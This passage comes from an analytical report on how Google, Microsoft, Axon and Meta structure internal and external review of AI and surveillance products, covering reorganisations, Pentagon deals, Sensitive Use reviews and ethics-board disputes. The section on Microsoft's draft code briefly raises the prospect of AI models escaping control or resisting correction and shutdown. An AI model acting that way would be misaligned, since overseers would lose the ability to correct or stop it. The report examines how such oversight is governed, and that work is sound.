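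Two military decisions in early 2026 show how Google has worked without the list. In February the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. If the review was the real reason, Google's reviewers could still stop a weapons project a year after the company removed its ban. But outsiders learned of the review only because journalists saw the records.

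Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work. News reports quoted by Turner describe a clause under which Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and requires it to help adjust safety settings when the government asks. Turner doubts that Google can still apply its benefit test, because the company will not know what the Pentagon does with the model.

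Before the deal, Turner had proposed a seven-member review body with two seats for Google Cloud. It could have delayed a contract by at most ten days and would have had no veto. But if managers overrode its advice, the override would have appeared in an annual report to all of Google's AI employees, and dissolving the body would have required giving notice and disclosing its unresolved findings. Hassabis referred the plan to two senior policy staff, and Turner says he never received their assessment. He resigned after Google signed. His essay is one participant's account and mostly leaves out what people told him in private.

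DeepMind also signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google cannot rewrite the pledge, because it belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. But the pledge gives nobody the authority to decide whether a signatory has broken it, and does not specify what happens if one has. Turner thinks that signatories who stayed after the Pentagon deal have broken their word. A signatory could answer that selling a general-purpose model without a binding ban on weapons does not amount to supporting them.

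Staff protest had a longer effect than Google's written ban. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had given up a military contract after the 2018 protests and they worried it might back out again.

### Who the reviewers answered to

Google changed its reviewers' managers about as often as it changed its rules. In February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, the company put its responsible-AI research teams under Marian Croak, a vice-president who reported to Dean. The Ethical AI researchers therefore still answered, through Croak, to Dean, who had defended the decision on Gebru's paper.

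| Date | Who moved | New place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible-AI research teams | A new group under Croak in Google Research |
| Early 2024 | Most of Gennai's team of about 30 | Trust and Safety, part of global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible-AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | About 90 responsibility staff in DeepMind | Global affairs |

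In early 2024, Google broke up the team that had reviewed Bard. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* cites sources who said that Gennai had suddenly left her role, that 90% of her staff had moved to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and that the other 10%, about three people, had stayed where they were. No one appears to have lost their job.

In April, Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving its responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and that he expected the change to make responsibility clearer. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* recounts that two months earlier Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people because it produced historically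 inaccurate pictures, which Pichai called "completely unacceptable". Such a visible failure was a good reason to involve reviewers earlier, but Pichai's note presented the reorganisation as a way to work faster.

The 2026 move went in the opposite direction, weeks after a change of leadership. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would give up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory, would oversee Gemini's development and report to Pichai. Dean was leaving to start a new company. As Google's chief scientist, he would have appointed the members of Turner's proposed review body, and a safeguard that relies on one sympathetic executive can disappear when that executive changes jobs.

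The 90 people do work that depends on early access to models. They test whether Gemini could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and study how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Staff feared for their independence and told managers they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

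Google's argument has some merit. Laurie Richardson, head of Trust and Safety, and Helen King, head of responsibility at DeepMind, jointly introduced the company's annual report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, in February 2026 (Richardson and King, 2026). Richardson's group worked in global affairs and King's in the laboratory, so a problem that began in a model and appeared in a product could cross two chains of command. A single organisation might handle it better.

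### Close to the models or independent of their builders

Reviewers in the practitioner studies depended on early consultation and personal contacts, which supports the staff's worry about access. A tester who works beside the people training Gemini may hear about a new ability months before it appears in a formal report. If the same tester works in another division, they may have to ask for access, and a busy engineer can put off answering.

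Keeping reviewers close to the product team has a drawback too. If the team had stayed in DeepMind, it would have ultimately reported to Kavukcuoglu, who is also responsible for releasing Gemini models. The reviewers and the product team would have shared a boss with a reason to launch, as in the medicine chatbot example. Moving the team to global affairs removes that conflict but introduces another. The lobbyists there try to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with AI, and evidence that a model helps with biological weapons would make their job harder.

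There is little sign that placing reviewers in global affairs protects them better. Gennai's team was already in global affairs when Google split the team in early 2024. If it was also there in March 2023, the two people who reviewed Bard reported through a different chain of managers from the engineers who built it, and their recommendation still did not stop the launch.

Hassabis has made a broader case for influencing safety decisions from inside the company. DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 on a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They later tried to obtain a separate legal structure, which Pichai refused. In an interview for *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, Hassabis concluded that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that rules written years in advance would probably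 draw the line in the wrong place. He thought it was better to earn colleagues' trust and be present when a safety question came up.

Turner replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and no duty to tell anyone what happened. He points to the classified contract, which Google signed without binding limits on weapons or surveillance while Hassabis was running DeepMind. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. This kind of influence is almost impossible to check from outside, which is a reason not to rely on it alone, even if some of it is real.

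Google could let reviewers work beside the Gemini engineers and see every model before release, and still have someone with no stake in the launch set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. At present the company appoints and pays its reviewers, decides what they see and publish, and can overrule them without telling the public. The latest move, which was due to take effect in early September 2026, changes which executives hold these powers. In its reported explanation, Google does not say whether the 90 people will keep their access to unreleased models or who can overrule them if they object to a launch.

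## Microsoft: a central office that reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft has kept a central programme for reviewing its riskiest AI projects since 2019, whereas Google moved its reviewers from one division to another. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews, writes the company's rules and advises product teams. It can attach conditions to a product, and Microsoft has turned down some business after these reviews.

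### How a project reaches the reviewers

The rules are in the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft first wrote in 2019 and revised and published in 2022. The 2022 version requires a team to complete an impact assessment early, usually while it is still deciding what the product should do. The team describes the intended uses, the people who could benefit or be harmed, and what might go wrong. It has to update the assessment at least once a year and before each new release stage.

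More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the standard for 2026. According to Microsoft, it now has core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, and extra ones for cases such as AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. In its answers to the OECD, Microsoft describes three classes of use that need special attention.

| Class | Which uses it covers | What happens |
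|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Uses on a list that the Office of Responsible AI writes and updates | Specific limits apply, usually on development or deployment |
| Sensitive | Uses that could seriously affect life opportunities, physical safety or human rights | The team must notify the office and take extra steps |
| Unsupported | Foreseeable uses that the team did not design or test the system for, or that Microsoft advises against | The team considers them in its impact assessment |

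The restricted class comes closest to an outright ban. Under the 2026 rules for AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, a restricted deployment cannot proceed. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company added some restricted uses to match the practices banned by the EU's AI Act, and asked engineering teams whether existing products might break the new rules.

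Microsoft requires a Sensitive Use review for any project whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets healthcare first would meet the first test, and cameras in public places would meet the third if they discouraged people from assembling.

The product team supplies the information for this decision by answering a few factual questions about its project, and an automated process assigns the requirements. This makes thousands of cases manageable, but a team that misunderstands its own product could miss a review it needs. The data scientist in Nahar and colleagues' study who immediately said a project raised no concerns might answer these questions just as confidently. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, but it doesn't say in its account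 of the process how often they find a misclassified project.

### Who decides

Sensitive cases go to specialists in fields such as engineering, law, security and social science, who can consult a panel of experts from elsewhere in Microsoft. The specialists then issue requirements, which often go beyond the general standard. The 2025 and 2026 reports do not explain who makes the final decision if a product team rejects those requirements.

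The company's Responsible AI Council meets every quarter under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the company, and many of them run businesses that the rules restrain. The programme's leaders also report to a committee of the board. Quarterly meetings allow the council to check whether divisions follow the rules, but they are a slow way to settle a dispute about next week's launch.

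Microsoft has more precise rules for the most advanced models it builds itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires staff to rate these models as low, medium, high or critical risk in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. For instance, a model is rated high if it gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help in making and delivering a known chemical or biological weapon. Safeguards must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before release.

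Staff then send the test results and a recommendation for deployment to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff have to argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely. The executives or their delegates make the final decision and judge whether staff made the assessment in good faith. The framework doesn't cover what happens if staff refuse to recommend deployment and an executive wants to go ahead.

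The framework also provides for internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting, and Microsoft promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns. Microsoft can still change the framework, and outsiders cannot prevent it from doing so. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before the company adopts them, and Microsoft promises to publish important ones within 30 days.

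### A radiology tool under review

The 2025 report describes the review of Smart Impression, a feature that helps radiologists write reports. After a radiologist records the findings from a scan, a language model drafts the "impression", a summary that guides the patient's care. The main danger was that the draft might not match the findings. It could mention something the radiologist had not found or leave out where in the body a problem was.

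Generative AI in a tool that supports medical decisions counts as a sensitive use, so the product team had to work with the reviewers. For each release, it used automated tests and practising radiologists to look for different kinds of mismatch. It also added several safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements:

- The feature stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft.
- A message tells the radiologist to check the AI-generated text, which cannot enter the patient's record without their approval.
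- Radiologists can report problems from within the tool.
- Customers receive documentation on what the feature can do and where it may fail.

Microsoft then ran a private preview in which more than 100 radiologists generated 40,000 reports. The team interviewed users, visited three sites and adjusted the model before offering it more widely. By the end of the public preview, radiologists accepted half the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits.

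Acceptance is a weak measure of accuracy, because a hurried radiologist may approve a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft lists over-reliance as a common concern in its health reviews. Its account of Smart Impression doesn't give the rate of mismatches before or after the safeguards. The reviewers clearly influenced the product, but the published account describes no disagreement with them, so the case doesn't show whether they could have stopped it.

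Copilot Health, which Microsoft offered to selected American adults in May 2026, is the closest real counterpart to the medicine chatbot in the first section. Its Sensitive Use review identified two main risks: answers without credible sources, and answers without enough information about the user. For example, someone might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long flight. The team made the chatbot ask follow-up questions and favour trusted medical sources, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft does not say whether this work delayed the launch.

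In another case, testers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce pictures of children even though the user hadn't asked for them. The team made the child-safety filter stricter, even though it knew this would also block some harmless images.

### What the published counts leave out

The two reports give several measures of how much reviewing Microsoft does.

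| Measure | Period | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases submitted for expert guidance | 2024 | More than 1,300 |
| Generative AI cases submitted for expert guidance | July 2025–June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive Use submissions | 2019–June 2026 | More than 1,900 |
| Sensitive Use submissions | July 2025–June 2026 | More than 450 |
| AI Red Team operations | 2024 | 67 |
| AI Red Team operations | 2025 | More than 100 |

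Nearly a quarter of all Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 came in the latest twelve months. More than 30% of these cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft staff were building for particular customers. In 2024, generative AI accounted for 77% of Sensitive Use consultations.

The chapters on release decisions in the two reports don't give the number of projects that Microsoft refused, delayed or changed after review, or the number of times an executive overrode the reviewers. It is also unclear how many of the 450 cases have ended in a decision, because Microsoft describes them as "submitted" in some places and "reviewed" in others.

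A count of refusals would be hard to interpret on its own. A low number might mean that reviewers approve almost everything, or that teams drop bad ideas before submitting them. Microsoft could make the number more useful by also publishing how many projects teams withdrew during review, how many launches were delayed, and how often reviewers and product managers took a dispute to a more senior executive.

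Outside auditors examine part of the system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is evidence that Microsoft has a working management process for these products, but the public cannot learn from it what Microsoft's reviewers objected to or whether the company acted on their objections.

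### Products that Microsoft refused or withdrew

Microsoft has made a few individual refusals public. A police department in California wanted real-time face recognition in officers' body cameras and patrol cars. Microsoft called this use "premature" and declined, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The review helped persuade the company that society needed to debate face recognition and pass laws on it first. Smith gave a more specific reason when he spoke publicly about the refusal in April 2019. He said the system would misidentify women and people from minorities more often because its training images were mostly of white men.

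In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith explicitly committed Microsoft to not selling face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it, grounded in human rights. Other customers can apply for the technology under a "limited access" policy, which requires Microsoft's approval and sets strict criteria for government agencies.

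Microsoft has also withdrawn a feature that was already on sale. In June 2022 it announced it would retire face-analysis tools designed to infer people's emotions and traits such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately, while existing customers had a year to stop using the tools. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and doubts about whether facial expressions mean the same thing across regions and groups. Microsoft kept some of the technology for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

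The 2022 decision took a product away from paying customers, which is good evidence that Microsoft's responsible-AI work could affect sales. But these examples all predate ChatGPT and the competition that followed it. The products Microsoft describes in detail in the release chapters of its 2025 and 2026 reports all reached users, which leaves outsiders without a recent, detailed example of a refusal. The reviewers may still be refusing things, since companies prefer to write about finished products.

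### The ethics team and the test in India

Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023, during wider cuts that affected 10,000 employees. Current and former employees said this left the company without a dedicated team to connect its AI principles to product design, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which summarises a report by the technology newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said its total investment in responsibility work was increasing.

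That reply has some support. Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the company's responsible-AI community grew from 350 to more than 400 members in the second half of 2023. But that community includes people who work inside product groups, and we can't tell from the headcount whether they took over the lost team's work or had time to do it.

Platformer reported that the ethics team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At that time, a corporate vice-president told staff that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting heavy pressure on the company to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. On this account, Scott was pressing for speed while helping to lead the council that oversaw responsible AI.

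The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator could damage artists' livelihoods by imitating their style, and suggested blocking the names of living artists from users' requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft started testing the tool in some countries without adopting the proposal. The company said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 the New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After publication, Microsoft confirmed that some of the tests had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

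Microsoft described the tests as small, and the board later approved the technology. A limited trial can be a sensible way to find problems before a general release, but these tests involved real users, and the board could not protect them from a test it had not reviewed. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop the wider launch. An approval rule needs some way to keep a model from users until the board approves it, such as a technical lock that only the board can open.

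### What the reviewers could not see on Azure

Once Microsoft has sold a service, it relies heavily on customers to follow its terms. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* requires customers to put controls on the inputs and outputs of the applications they build. Compliance is difficult to check when the customer's data is private, as a case involving the Israeli military showed.

In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

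Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to oversee a new review. On 25 September, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records showing that the Israeli defence ministry used Microsoft's AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off certain storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the ministry. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August article.

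The investigators had looked at Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, but not at the customer's files. Smith said the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company's privacy commitments barred it from obtaining. Those commitments protect hospitals, journalists and businesses as well as armies, so giving Microsoft's reviewers access to everyone's files would be a poor solution.

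A Sensitive Use review might not have caught the problem before the sale either. Those reviews cover AI systems that Microsoft develops or deploys, but a customer can rent ordinary storage and decide later what to put in it. Reviewers could ask more questions before Microsoft sells large amounts of storage to an intelligence agency, but they would still depend on truthful answers. In this case, journalists with outside sources found what the first review had missed, and Microsoft could then act because it controlled the service.

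Microsoft dismissed several employees who had pressed for action in August 2025, after protests at its headquarters that included a sit-in in Smith's office. The company said they had broken its policies. An employer has legitimate reasons to stop people occupying an office, but the dismissals could discourage other employees from objecting in public.

### A draft code for future models

Microsoft's newest commitments concern the AI models it builds itself. When the company formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its Microsoft AI division, promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). A month later, he pledged in an interview to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’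 Super Intelligence*).

This second promise needs a test for when a system might escape control. The February 2026 framework lists loss of control among the dangers it tracks, but Microsoft was still researching how to measure it and how much risk to accept. Without a threshold, one manager could continue a project that another would stop, and both could be keeping the promise in good faith.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model that can finish a task only by breaking the rules must fail the task.

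Under the draft code, Microsoft's AI must also never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, and Suleyman said the company would then use the code to train its models. At publication the code was still a proposal, so it committed the company to very little.

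Parts of a final version of the code could be explicit enough for outsiders to check. If a released model tried to prevent its own shutdown, a tester could document the breach. A rule about communicating clearly leaves more room for argument about whether a model broke it. The most worrying behaviour might appear inside Microsoft before release, when outside testers would need the company's permission to look for it.

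The reported rules restrict what models may do, but Microsoft's managers would still write the rules, train the models and decide whether a failed test should delay a release. Customers could enforce the rules if Microsoft included them in its contracts. An outside evaluator could do more to protect the public if Microsoft gave it access to unreleased models, the right to publish its findings, and a veto that the executives responsible for the launch could not override.

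## Axon and Meta: outside boards with and without binding powers

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. From 2018 to 2022, it showed an outside board its products early and gave the board considerable freedom to publish, but no veto. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only on individual Facebook and Instagram posts.

### How Axon's board worked

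Axon created its AI ethics board to advise it on AI for policing, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The eleven members included computer scientists, lawyers, civil-liberties specialists and people who had led police forces. Axon chose the first members, who suggested later ones for the whole board to ratify. Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates Axon invited declined to join. About forty organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in an open letter that the board would have no legitimacy unless people from heavily policed communities were central to its work.

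Axon paid board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, plus travel. Some gave the meeting fee to charity or refused it. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that drafted the agendas and helped write the report. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. The members had careers elsewhere, so they could give up $15,000 a year far more easily than an employee can give up a salary.

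Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and to explain what data it had used to train its algorithms. Members sent written questions to engineers, and as of June 2019 Axon had never refused them information. In the early meetings, Axon's presentations left little time for discussion, and members once learned about a product only shortly before they had to debate it. The company then began sending briefings and short videos in advance. Employees with ethical concerns could take them to a designated board member.

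The members signed limited non-disclosure agreements that let them speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but not about anything still in development or abandoned. This encouraged engineers to be candid, but if the board persuaded Axon to drop a product early, the public might never hear of it. Axon had promised at the launch to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work.

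### The promise on face recognition

The board spent much of its first year on face recognition and examined particular uses of it. Members saw a benefit in confirming the identity of a driver without a licence, but didn't know how often police needed to do this. They were more worried about finding people with open arrest warrants, because most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

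In June 2019, Axon's ethics board concluded that face-matching technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board said the technology would first have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and the company agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). TriplePundit reported the promise with the qualification "at least not at this time".

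Police agencies wanted face matching, so the promise could have cost Axon sales. But Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on the feature at the time. Like Google Cloud's refusal of the credit-scoring project, the promise concerned a possible product and did not delay a launch.

The board also influenced products that Axon was building. The Policing Project reported in *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* that the company adopted nearly all the board's advice on Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars that reads number plates. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

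### The vote against the Taser drone

Axon brought the board a harder case, Project ION, more than a year before the vote. Police would use a drone armed with a Taser where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reports that members quickly ruled out some uses, such as controlling protests, but saw the appeal of others. Police members recalled incidents in their own departments where such a drone might have saved a life.

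Members worried about what would happen after Axon sold it. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies of very uneven quality, and the Policing Project had collected cases of officers using ordinary Tasers on schoolchildren and people in handcuffs. Members also feared that officers would use force more readily from a distance. In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. They knew Axon might run one anyway, so they had worked out the controls it would need. They then began to prepare a public report.

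On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other possible targets of mass shootings. The board had never evaluated that use, and it had warned for years against the kind of constant camera surveillance the plan relied on.

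In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which Axon's own principles required. Members had only a few days' notice. They agreed on a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", which Axon itself posted on Twitter soon after the announcement, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

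Smith said he wanted to start a public conversation about a technology that could save lives, and that he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. Friedman pointed out in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that Axon would not have a product for a couple of years. His objection is persuasive because Axon could have consulted its board for a month without delaying any sales.

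On Sunday 5 June, Axon said it was pausing the project. *Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022) reported that a board member was already describing an exodus. Nine of the twelve members resigned the next day. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known their role was "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that the company had now bypassed its commitment to consult them. One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the pilot, so the resignations were about the broken commitment as well as the drone.

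Axon kept pursuing the idea. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, and Axon described Taser drones in schools as an idea still a long way from being a product. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale.

By then Axon had a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, introduced in September 2022. An Axon executive vice-president leads the council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup could find no reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

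### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon kept face recognition off police officers' cameras for three and a half years after the resignations, so its promise outlasted the board that had obtained it. Then, on 2 December 2025, Axon announced a trial of the technology with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

About 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with two watch lists. One held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and the other held 724 people with serious criminal warrants. According to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, the trial was limited to daylight, officers in the field did not learn of matches, and trained staff reviewed the results later. Axon declined to name the outside supplier of the software. CBC News later obtained records showing that it was Corsight AI, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines*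 (2026).

Smith's *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) describes the 2019 decision as a pause and the trial as research, "not a launch". That is a fair reading of the promise, since the board had left open whether the technology might become acceptable. But Smith also wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout, consulted its new advisory council, and now considered the technology accurate enough to test in the field.

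Axon had not shown the public that it had met the old board's conditions. It told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. A field trial in which officers cannot act on a match is a reasonable way to measure errors, but outsiders need to see the measurements to judge whether the next step is justified.

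The old board had also said that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. The civilian commission that oversees Edmonton's police had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objections. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the required privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. She said the police needed her approval, and the police replied that they only had to submit the assessment. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked to extend the trial into January. The police were expected to publish a report before going further. The commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026.

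Axon's promise was an explicit commitment, because anyone could see whether its cameras recognised faces. But it was not independent, since the company decided when the technology was ready and the people who had set the conditions were no longer there to disagree.

Google's outside council never gave any advice. The company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, telling Vox that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The staff had forced Google to abandon the council but had not gained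 any power over its products.

### Meta's internal teams and automated reviews

In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its internal Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who advised on possible harms from new products. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although it did not guarantee them jobs.

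Meta had a separate Responsible AI team until November 2023. The Information reported that the company had moved most of the team's members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. The change may have brought the staff closer to the engineers, as Google intended with its 2024 reorganisation, but it also placed them under managers with products to ship.

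The next change was to the launch review. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go out. They would no longer do so by default, but a person would review a project if it raised new risks or the product team asked for help.

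Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Automating routine checks makes sense for a company that changes its products constantly, and it could free reviewers for harder cases. The danger is that a launch that used to wait for a reviewer's approval now goes ahead unless somebody recognises that it needs review, and the first person who could notice works on the product.

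### Chatbot rules that reviewers approved

Three months later, Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist.

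Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were mistaken and contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its policy inconsistently. Other passages that Reuters had questioned remained unchanged.

Reuters described no dispute among Meta's reviewers like the one over Google's Bard. A veto for the chief ethicist would have made no difference, because the chief ethicist was among those who approved the rules. The approval also shows why the number of departments that sign a document is weak evidence of its quality. Each department may check only its own concern, or assume that another has dealt with the worst problems, as some product managers interviewed by Smith, Luka and colleagues did. Journalists who read the rules got part of them removed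 within weeks.

### How the Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board picks a small number of these cases. A panel examines the post, Meta's rules and the company's human rights responsibilities, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the panel's decision. Meta must then carry out the decision unless doing so would break the law, and must apply it to identical posts in the same context where it can.

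Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust pays the Board's members and staff. Unlike Anthropic's trust, which elects company directors, it has no say in running the company. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the Board will eventually need more, so Meta keeps some influence through decisions about future funding.

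The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply in public, normally within 60 days, but may refuse. In a June 2023 case from Cambodia, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts.

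In a December 2025 report, the Board said it had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had implemented 75% of them. The Board has a reason to show that it is useful, and its percentage counts a minor change in wording the same as a major change in policy. The figure also excludes decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had first studied their effects on human rights, much the same complaint that Axon's board had made about the drone.

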